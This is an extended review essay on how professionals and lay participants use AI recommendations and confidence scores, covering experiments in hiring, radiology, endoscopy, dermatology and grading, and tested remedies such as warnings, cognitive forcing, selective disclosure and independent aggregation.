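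The 53% in the table is also puzzling. Recruiters who ignored the 75%-accurate AI and were right 72% of the time would agree with it in about 61% of cases if their errors were independent of the AI's. To agree in only 53% and be right 75% of the time, they would have had to reject about 95% of the AI's wrong recommendations, which is implausible for people who were wrong so often on their own. The follow rates are therefore safer to use for ranking the groups than for measuring how often recruiters' answers matched the AI's.

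### How a better AI could lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking takes effort. Suppose the reviewer can accept an AI report or investigate the fault herself. Investigating always reveals the true cause, but she dislikes the effort as much as a 20% chance of being wrong. She will therefore investigate only if the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. With a 75% accurate system, she investigates every fault and is always right. With an 85% accurate system, she accepts every report and is right 85% of the time. With a perfect system, she is always right again. Her accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves.

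In this model, the reviewer is acting sensibly, because being right 85% of the time with no effort is worth more to her than being right every time but losing 20 points to the effort of investigating. The loss falls on her employer, who wants the faults investigated but doesn't do the investigating. A clearer accuracy score wouldn't help, since she already understands the score.

The model also assumes that people who make an effort will do much better than the AI, but the recruiters didn't. Even the group that took the longest was right only 75% of the time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have gained about ten percentage points by accepting everything it recommended. By that standard, they followed it too little, although Dell'Acqua presents the experiment as a warning about delegating too much. Recruiters with the nearly perfect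 AI also overruled it about 15% of the time, and were almost always wrong when they did.

Collins also objects that the descriptions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. The 85% AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI was said to have performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspects that the percentages themselves had no effect. The recommendations also differed between groups, but recruiters had little chance to notice, because in eight practice cases an 85% AI makes about one error on average and a 75% AI makes two. The difference between the groups therefore probably came more from the description than from experience with the AI, though it isn't possible to tell whether the percentage or the wording mattered.

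According to Dell'Acqua, the weaker AI mainly helped experienced recruiters. Compared with having no AI, it raised their accuracy by three percentage points and less experienced recruiters' accuracy by less than one. The nearly perfect AI raised accuracy by 17 points for less experienced recruiters but only 11 for experienced ones, because the experienced recruiters overruled it more often. These differences are uncertain because only 49 recruiters counted as less experienced, or about twelve in each group.

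### Radiologists and AI probabilities

The recruiters had one figure for the whole system. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists received case-specific scores. They read chest X-rays of past patients, estimated the probability of various conditions and decided whether each needed treatment or follow-up. On some cases they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Beforehand, they had read how the AI performed compared with radiologists and seen its output for fifty example patients.

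Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists. By this standard, the AI ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did. Radiologists' estimates were about 4% closer to the panel's verdict when they had the clinical history. Seeing the AI's probabilities brought their estimates 18% closer to those probabilities but, on average, no closer to the panel's verdict.

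This average includes both gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it gave a mid-range probability. They also improved on cases where they had been unsure, but got worse where they had been confident that nothing was wrong. People who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment would never do worse on average because of the extra information.

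To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

log-odds of final belief = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds of own belief

An ideal reader has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent of what they had already seen, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray.

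The second error can be worse than the first. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 20%. The AI's estimate is 40%, which is six times the odds at the 10% base rate. If she treats that estimate as independent evidence and gives it full weight, her own estimate jumps to 60%. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds no new information, and she should stay at 20%. If she gives it half the weight that independent evidence would deserve (b = 0.5), she ends at 38%.

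Underweighting the AI can't by itself make a radiologist worse off, because she still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. In the example, underweighting limits the damage, and training that only encouraged her to trust the AI more would push her from 38% towards 60%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

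Carelessness and simple distrust don't explain these results well. The participating radiologists spent about 4% longer on a case when they had the AI's probabilities. They also agreed with the panel about as well as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. Only 16% of the participants who answered a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate.

### Endoscopists and dermatologists

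Another group of doctors did better at telling good advice from bad. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 21 endoscopists whether growths in 504 colonoscopy video clips were adenomas, a type that can become cancerous. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists saw the same clips with an on-screen AI diagnosis that could change from moment to moment. The correct answers came from laboratory analysis of the tissue.

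The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Correct AI advice multiplied an endoscopist's odds of being right by about 3.5. Wrong advice had a smaller effect, cutting those odds by nearly half.

The AI gave no confidence score, but the endoscopists inferred its confidence from whether its diagnosis held steady or kept flickering. For each level of confidence they perceived, the table shows how often the AI was right and how often endoscopists who had disagreed with it switched to its answer.

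| Perceived AI confidence | AI correct | Changed to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 67% | 28% |
| Low | 72% | 44% |
| High | 86% | 83% |
| Very high | 91% | 89% |

The endoscopists' own confidence made less difference. They changed to the AI's answer 74% of the time when their confidence had been low and 60% of the time when it had been very high. They rated the AI's confidence in the same session, so some may have rated it as confident because they had come to agree with its answer. They would also have changed some answers on a second viewing without any AI, but how many is unknown because no group watched twice without it.

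Reverberi and colleagues write that endoscopists and AI together outperformed either alone. Whether they outperformed the AI alone depends on how one counts the 14% of clips on which endoscopists found the AI's output unclear. The AI's accuracy is 73% if all of those clips count as errors and 85% if they are left out. If they were decided at random, as by a coin toss, the AI alone would score about 80%, the same as the endoscopists with its help.

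Dermatologists were much less willing to change their minds. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI's advice. The researchers controlled which advice was wrong. The dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience and took part unpaid.

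AI advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by only one percentage point. They switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) when they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 82 of 569 cases (14%) when they were right and the AI was wrong. Küper and colleagues report slightly stronger reliance on correct advice overall (Cohen's d = 0.1), but these switching rates show the opposite pattern. Accuracy still rose because cases where only the AI was right were more than twice as common as cases where only the dermatologist was right. Always taking the AI's answer would have raised accuracy by about 15 points, assuming each dermatologist judged all 24 sets.

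More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. This would have been sensible if experience had made them much more accurate than the AI, but the group as a whole missed most of the available gain.

### Why professionals err in different ways

Some of the apparent conflict between these results comes from the studies' different standards of comparison. Dell'Acqua compares recruiters with other recruiters who had a weaker AI, and finds that a better AI led to less effort. Agarwal and colleagues compare radiologists with an ideal reader, and find that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The same recruiter can spend less time on each application because she has a good AI, and still overrule it too often.

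Differences between the tasks probably matter too. Recruiters had to open each section of an application to read it, so accepting a recommendation saved work. Radiologists had the X-ray in front of them and had to give a probability for each condition anyway. When they could see the patient's history, which the AI never used, they also had useful information to add. Recruiters had only the application, and years of hiring may not teach people to estimate mathematical ability from a CV.

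Pay is a less convincing explanation. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that paid them by the case, which should have tempted them to accept the AI's output and move on, but they slowed down. Agarwal and colleagues also offered a randomly chosen group of them a bonus for accuracy, and the bonus did not significantly change the AI's effects.

Some apparent errors may come from professionals trying to avoid worse ones. Wrong advice misled expert endoscopists more than less experienced ones, mainly because the experts accepted more false warnings of an adenoma. Reverberi and colleagues consider this prudent, because missing an adenoma is worse than removing a harmless growth. A measure that counts both errors equally would record that caution as overreliance.

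These explanations are still guesses, because no study gave the same professionals both kinds of task. The reviewer's work resembles the recruiters' because opening the maintenance records takes time. It also resembles the radiologists' because the AI has often read the same records she has, just as it read the same X-rays they did.

### Scores in daily work

Even experiments with professionals usually take place away from the job. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), Chen, Sadeh and colleagues tested a planning tool with 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber. The tool recommended when to work and estimated the drivers' earnings, which they could compare with their actual income.

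Chen and colleagues compared four displays. The basic one gave a single estimate of earnings for the week and for each hour. The second replaced the weekly estimate with daily ones. The third added a pessimistic figure, which earnings should fall below one time in ten, and an optimistic figure, which they should exceed one time in ten. The fourth used the same ranges with more cautious wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

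Drivers' trust in the tool, and their willingness to plan with it, depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were. Ranges increased trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to reduce it by drawing attention to possible errors. One likely reason is that actual earnings will fall short of even a perfect single estimate about half the time, but should fall below the bottom of a good range only one time in ten. Finer detail and cautious wording made drivers more willing to use the tool even when their trust was low. These results are tentative because only about 13 drivers saw each display, and the study doesn't show that drivers who were more willing to follow a schedule earned more by doing so.

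De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score that estimates the risk to the child. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. The researchers worked out what those scores should have been and compared how workers responded to right and wrong ones. Workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

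An accident like this is a natural experiment, where events outside the researchers' control create the comparison they need. No researcher could deliberately show hotline workers false scores about real children. Participants in a laboratory may also expect some of the advice to be wrong, and they lose at most a small bonus if they miss an error. The hotline workers were doing their normal job. They had other information about the family, and their mistakes had real consequences.

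But the errors weren't randomly assigned, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the decision. A score that omits facts in a family's file is also easier to doubt than one from a model that weighs all the facts badly. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the system should have displayed, not a wrong prediction about the child.

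Success in a controlled study may not carry over to ordinary practice. In *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) report that AI software for detecting growths during colonoscopies did well in randomised trials, but that several trials under more ordinary conditions, including their own, did not reproduce the benefit. These trials tested the software as a whole, not the effect of a score.

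### Pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (a standardised difference of −0.23). The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The recruiters with the 85% AI fit this pattern, since its help made them slightly more accurate but they still did much worse than the AI would have done alone.

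Studies in healthcare often look more favourable. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and classed the findings of 121 (86%) as positive. They warn that this figure doesn't estimate how well clinicians and AI work together, because a positive finding could mean better accuracy, time saved or that users liked the system. Of 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 can't show whether the clinician added anything to the AI. Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which clinicians and AI together seldom did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone.

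Neither synthesis isolates the effect of a score. Strong and colleagues group confidence scores with heatmaps and explanations based on similar cases. Of the 53 studies in that category, 38 reported benefits such as better accuracy, and 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. Some studies found both. These counts don't show how often a confidence score helped. Trust is also hard to compare, because only 57 of the 140 studies measured it, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-reports.

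Even a category limited to confidence scores would mix calibrated scores with misleading ones, and misleading scores made the AI less useful in the experiment with city photographs. An average of these results would describe neither kind of score. Researchers also shouldn't pool results for system-level and item-level scores, because the two help with different decisions.

Pooling effects on accuracy can hide a label's effect on behaviour, even when that effect is the same in every study. Suppose two experiments test the same label on people who are right 70% of the time on their own and can't tell good advice from bad. In both, the label raises the switch fraction by 20 percentage points. If the AI is 80% accurate in one experiment and 60% in the other, the label raises people's accuracy by two points in the first and lowers it by two in the second, so the average effect on accuracy is zero.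 To avoid this, a pooled analysis would need each study's switch fraction, the accuracy of its AI and the accuracy of its participants working alone.

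## Tested ways to improve how people use scores

A change that makes people follow an AI system less will help those who follow it too much but hurt those who already follow it too little. If people can't tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, the change may only replace one mistake, accepting bad advice, with another, rejecting good advice. A trial therefore has to count both mistakes.

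### Warnings against following too much

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested this in three experiments. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether an image contained more dark or more light cells. An AI's diagnosis appeared above each of the first 60 images. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same mix of dark and light cells. Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI.

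Unlike the speed-dating and loan experiments, the first experiment compared two wordings of the same score. Some of the 175 students read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, others read that 20% were wrong, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two groups of about equal size.

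| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error over accuracy. Students who read about the 20% error rate made fewer mistakes than those who read nothing, though the difference was reliable only on the last five of the ten images. The difference between the error and accuracy wordings could easily be due to chance. The results lean towards the framing account, in which mentioning errors puts people off, rather than the prediction that a small error rate would make people follow an AI more, but they don't settle the question.

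The general warning worked in the second experiment, but in the third it made no reliable difference while people had the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that it still stopped people from copying the AI's bias once they no longer had it, because the warned group did about as well as people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did worse. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't reliably differ.

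A warning takes a few seconds to read, and here it did no visible harm, because people hardly needed the AI's correct advice. In the third experiment, people working alone made about two mistakes on the first 60 images, while people with the AI made about four, whether or not they were warned, so they would have done best to ignore it. Caution does more harm when an AI is more accurate than its users. With the city photographs, for example, people warned about an overconfident AI also accepted fewer of its right answers.

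### Thinking before seeing the advice

A stronger measure is to make people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos called such steps cognitive forcing. The steps included having people decide before seeing the advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, these steps reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

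Later work suggests that people who answer before seeing the AI's advice follow good advice less, as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task. Results were also mixed in the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, where reliance improved but discrimination got slightly worse.

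People may defend an answer they have already given, especially if they were sure of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles that asked them to pick the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. When the AI disagreed with them, they took its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% if they had been most confident.

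The students had read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 37% of the time on their own, so those who believed that figure and knew their own accuracy should have followed the AI whenever they disagreed with it. Their accuracy rose to 50% after they saw the AI's answer. The explanation then raised their confidence but barely changed their accuracy.

But the 76% was a poor guide to these puzzles. It roughly summarized the scores of two different models, 88% on a standard test set and 62.5% on 16 puzzles. Cohen and colleagues' percentages imply that the AI was right in only about 52% of the disagreements, while the students' final answers were right in about 49%, so following the AI every time would have gained them only a few percentage points.

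### Abstention and experts who follow too little

People who consider themselves experts often reject good advice, and one possible reason is that they tire of assessing it. An AI that sometimes abstains from giving advice would leave them less to assess. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, using a preregistered experiment, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

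The 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, answering each one before seeing the AI's response. The AI gave one group advice on every decision, but gave the other group none on two decisions chosen at random from the third to sixth. All its recommendations were sound, and participants weren't told whether their own answers were sound. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

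| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73% | 68% |

The effect of abstention differed reliably between self-rated experts and everyone else, although the fall among the others could be due to chance. There were about three times as many of the others as experts, so the two changes almost cancel out across the whole sample, and the average alone would suggest that abstention had little or no effect.

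Abstention seems to have kept experts willing to accept advice more than it increased their willingness. When their first answer was wrong, experts in both groups initially accepted the AI's correction about 60% of the time. Later, acceptance fell to 41% among experts whose AI always advised, but was 67% among those whose AI had abstained. In an exploratory analysis, abstention also improved experts' final accuracy relative to everyone else's.

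Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort, but they estimate that this explains only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained rated their effort at 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for the other experts.

Another explanation is that the AI that always advised was more irritating. On two decisions, instead of staying silent, it recommended an alternative even to people who had already picked an equally good option. The researchers found no sign that experts accepted less advice later if the AI had disagreed with them more, but with so few experts they could easily have missed such an effect.

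Participants read that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but it actually abstained at random. This design isolates how people react to silence but doesn't test the main attraction of abstention, which is that a system could withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. The experiment also can't show how people would treat advice that was sometimes bad, and making experts more receptive to such advice could do harm.

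### Helping people tell good answers from bad

To catch an AI's errors without rejecting its good answers, people need information that differs between good and bad answers. Whether an explanation or a confidence score provides that information seems to depend on the task.

In a second study, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten visual puzzles, six of which the AI got right. Students without AI were right 25% of the time. The others were in four groups. One saw only the AI's answer, and the other three also saw either a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap of influential parts of the image, or the probability the AI gave each option. These four groups scored between 54% and 61%, with no reliable differences between them. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities found the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 16% for students who saw written explanations,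 but even this gap fell just short of statistical significance.

A third study had a different result. In it, 80 students answered ten questions from a law-school admission test, and the AI was again right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
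| Explanation by an expert | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89% | 48% | 73% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, and they scored higher than the AI's own 60%. Showing probabilities helped little because the model often gave its wrong answers probabilities close to 100%. Readers can check each step of a written argument against the text of a logic question, but to check an argument about shapes they have to translate it back into the picture.

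That account is plausible but untested, since the studies also used different models and different questions. Each group had only 20 students. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in error correction, so one of the two may be a mistake. They don't say whether reading explanations took longer. Even with the best display, students missed the right answer on more than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

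### Showing advice only where it helps

If some advice tends to mislead people, a designer can hide it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call this selective disclosure and base it on the value of information:

value of showing the advice = people's error rate without it − their error rate with it

If people misjudge 30% of a certain kind of email alone and 20% with advice, the value of the advice is ten percentage points. If their error rate rises to 35% with advice, the value is minus five points and the system should not show the advice. The two error rates have to come from different people, because nobody can judge the same email for the first time both with and without advice. The researchers trained a model on past decisions made with and without advice to estimate the value of advice for new cases.

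In past decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people were right 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. Showing advice on at most 30% of emails, those where the model predicted it would help most, would have raised accuracy to about 81%. Showing advice where the classifier was least certain never did better than showing none. Those emails are hard for the classifier, so its advice on them may well be wrong.

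Giacchetta and colleagues then tested their method on 545 people, who each judged 20 emails or 20 blurred photographs. Each person could see advice on no more than six of the 20, or no more than 14. Some people chose when to see it, and the trained model selected when to show it to the others. On photographs, people were right 80% of the time when the model selected and 77% when they chose, a small but reliable difference. On emails, they were right 82% and 83% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

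People may have gained less on emails because they ignored more of the advice. They followed 96% of the email advice they had requested but only 85% of the unrequested advice. If they had always followed the unrequested advice, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 82%. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people followed requested advice more often because they value what they have chosen. But people presumably ask for advice when they are unsure, and would follow it more for that reason alone.

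Neither live test included a group that always saw advice or a group that never did. The tests therefore compare the method with letting people choose, but don't show whether it improves on the usual practice of showing all advice. The method also needs many past cases with known answers that people have judged both with and without the AI.

### Deciding which cases people see

Some cases may not need a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a way to decide which yes-or-no questions an AI should answer on its own, which it should pass to people, and whether those people should see the AI's score. The method requires calibrated probabilities and has three steps.

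The designer first takes cases with known answers, shows people the AI's probability that the answer is yes, and records how often people are right at each probability. This gives a curve, V(x), where x is the AI's probability. The curve reflects any distrust, overconfidence or loss of effort that the score causes, so the designer doesn't have to measure these separately.

The designer then compares V(x) with the AI's own accuracy, which is x when it answers yes and 1 − x when it answers no. The AI should decide alone in cases where it is more accurate than people who can see its score.

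For the remaining cases, the designer must decide whether to show exact scores. If scores of 30% and 70% are equally common and the designer hides which one a case has, people know only that the average is 50%. The designer should show the exact scores if people are more accurate, on average, when they see 30% or 70% than when they see 50%. If they are less accurate, perhaps because they stop checking when the AI leans one way, hiding the difference is better.

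The following example uses invented figures for 100 fault reports, where x is the AI's probability that the supplier's part is to blame.

| AI's probability | Reports | Reviewers' accuracy when they see it | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 88% | 95% |
| 30% | 20 | 76% | 70% |
| 70% | 20 | 76% | 70% |
| 95% | 30 | 88% | 95% |

Reviewers who see a score of 50% are right 75% of the time. The AI should therefore decide the 60 reports scored 5% or 95%, and will get 57 right. Reviewers should decide the other 40, and will get 30.4 right if they see the scores and 30 if they don't. The results of every other policy can be calculated the same way.

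| Policy | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reviewers decide everything and see no scores | 75.0 |
| Reviewers decide everything and see three levels (5%, 50% or 95%) | 82.8 |
| Reviewers decide everything and see exact scores | 83.2 |
| AI decides everything | 85.0 |
| AI decides the confident cases, reviewers the rest without scores | 87.0 |
| AI decides the confident cases, reviewers the rest with scores | 87.4 |

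Agarwal and colleagues tried the method in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true and had a financial incentive to be accurate. After measuring the curve, they predicted the accuracy of every policy in the table except letting the AI decide everything, then tested those five policies. Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about worked best, and showing people scores on the rest made no detectable difference. When people decided every case, seeing scores clearly helped, and scores shown as three levels helped about as much as exact figures.

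So the score was most useful on the cases where people were least needed. When the AI was confident, people who saw its score still followed it too little, which made them less accurate than the AI. This was mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, whereas the radiologists who saw AI probabilities had given too little weight to the AI's evidence. A display that made the AI look more trustworthy might therefore fail to address this overconfidence. Seeing accurate scores also made people put in less effort, but this did little harm.

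Cohen and colleagues made a similar calculation for their visual puzzles. They used the AI's answer when its first choice was far ahead of its second, and the student's answer otherwise. This rule would have raised accuracy from 61% to 70%, but they worked it out afterwards from the same students' responses and didn't test it on new data.

The best division of labour changes as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also combined their curve with the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in 2026. They estimated that the best policy would still send some statements to people but would barely beat letting the AI decide them all. They didn't need a new experiment for this because the curve describes the people rather than the model. The estimate assumes that people respond to a given score the same way under any policy.

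### Keeping the judgements separate

Another remedy, independent aggregation, removes the need for people to weigh advice. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides the case.

In the earlier example of a 70% accurate reviewer and an 80% accurate AI with independent errors, both were right in 56% of cases and they disagreed in 38%. If a colleague who is also right 70% of the time, independently of both, decided the cases where they disagreed, 70% of those decisions would be correct, which adds 26.6 percentage points. The final answer would then be right in about 83% of cases, compared with 80% for always following the AI. The colleague would have to make 38 extra judgements for every 100 cases.

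Berger and colleagues applied this procedure to the recorded answers in their ten datasets and compared it with showing people the AI's advice. Independent aggregation was more accurate in all ten, by an average of 4.5 percentage points (range 0.2 to 6.6). It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. They also compared it with 16 displays that explained the AI's answer. It did better than 11, about as well as two and worse than three.

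It did better because a second person was more willing to side with the AI than someone who had already disagreed with it was. The table covers cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who settled the disagreement | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

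Here second opinions reduced the problem of people following the AI too little, but they let through far more of its errors, since people tend to find the same cases hard as the AI does. Accuracy was about ten points higher than when people were shown advice on cases the AI got right, and 12 points lower on cases it got wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If those two differences stayed the same, the advantage would disappear with an AI that was right only about 53% of the time.

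Independent aggregation also fails when people are bad at the task. On the hotel reviews, people alone did little better than guessing, and the procedure would reach only about 70% accuracy if errors were independent, well below the AI's own 87%. All three displays that beat the procedure were tested on this task.

The comparison is between two people's work and one person's, so some of the benefit may come from the second person rather than from keeping the judgements separate. Berger and colleagues also simulated the procedure by pairing people who had worked alone, so nobody knew that a colleague might overrule them or that their answer would settle a dispute.

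The benefit of independent aggregation depends heavily on how accurate the second person is. Among the least accurate third of people, it beat AI advice by 17 points when the second person came from the most accurate third, but did about one point worse than advice when the second person also came from the least accurate third. An organisation with only a few very good reviewers could therefore reserve them for the disagreements.

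## Using scores when people oversee AI reports

The reviewer has to accept, check or reject each fault report, and she rarely learns whether she was right. In the experiments closest to her work, graders, annotators and translators saw an AI's mark or label before giving their own.

### When people see the AI's grade first

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed the teachers which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, worth 8, and others saw work with one, worth 2, so the 5 was always wrong by three points. The researchers attributed the 5 to a colleague for about half the teachers and to an AI system for the rest. The table shows the average gap between the teachers' own marks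 and the fair mark.

| Fair mark | 5 attributed to a colleague | 5 attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the 5 was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, though the unadjusted averages differ by only 14%. When the 5 was too high, where teachers thought it came from made no reliable difference to how much they corrected it.

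These differences are small compared with the error that remained in every group, even though teachers could work out the fair mark from the list. It's unclear how much of that error the suggested 5 caused, because every teacher saw an AI suggestion and some might have given weak work more than 2 anyway. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment, includes the missing comparison by having teachers grade some work without a suggestion.

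Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, and they gave those ratings after grading. This casts doubt on the explanation from Goulas and colleagues, who think teachers let the harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that suggestions had a much larger effect on labels. In the study, 410 people recruited online read quotes from community discussions, mostly about Covid vaccines, and marked which themes applied. Five people judged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen for the vaccine quotes. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, the majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not the screen identified the labels as coming from AI. People with suggestions felt more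 confident but didn't work faster.

This shift changed what a reader would conclude from the discussions. People applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four quotes when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw written suggestions. Themes are partly a matter of opinion, so the shift doesn't prove that errors rose.

It also raised GPT-4's own F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 0.47 when measured against people who had worked alone, but the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its suggestions. A company that calculates a system's accuracy from how often reviewers approve its reports would inflate the figure in the same way. Showing that figure on the next batch of reports could lead reviewers to approve even more of them.

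Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, hired 21 professional translators to rate translations in which an AI had already marked possible errors. The translators could change the marks before giving a score out of 100. They ended with 1.6 marked errors per passage, close to the AI's 1.5. Translators working without AI marked 0.5. The average score was 76.7 with the AI marks, down from 81.8 without them. The lower scores aren't necessarily less accurate, since translators working alone may have missed real errors.

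Zouhar and colleagues checked whether translators were still paying attention by replacing parts of some translations with nonsense that the AI left unmarked. Translators with AI marks caught 71% of these errors, and translators without them caught 56%. But those with AI marks scored the damaged version below the original less often, 76% of the time compared with 86%. Nonsense such as "squirrels are never" is also much easier to notice than a plausible but wrong date. Translators usually added no marks where the AI had made none. Zouhar and colleagues take this to mean that the AI found nearly all the errors, but it could also mean that translators stopped looking.

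People don't necessarily become less critical with practice. The translators made about as many changes at the end of the task as at the start, and they accepted fewer suggestions just after an obvious miss (73%) than just before one (84%). In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students accepted around 70% of suggested labels in both rounds.

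Good AI suggestions can improve people's grading. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones graded 50 essays, then saw an AI's scores, confidence and explanations and could revise their own scores. The trainees' agreement with reference scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, which could be due to chance, and the AI alone scored 0.73. Nobody revised their scores without AI, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the essays again.

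The trainees gained from an AI that graded better than they did, while the Greek teachers could only do worse by moving towards a mark that was always wrong. The reviewer doesn't know which situation she is in. None of these tasks involved a long report. Academic papers are closer to that length, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, an AI conference that supplied AI-written reviews alongside human ones. Most of the human reviewers who answered a survey said the AI review hadn't changed their evaluation, though a minority said it had. People can be influenced without noticing, so the survey can't show how much their evaluations changed.

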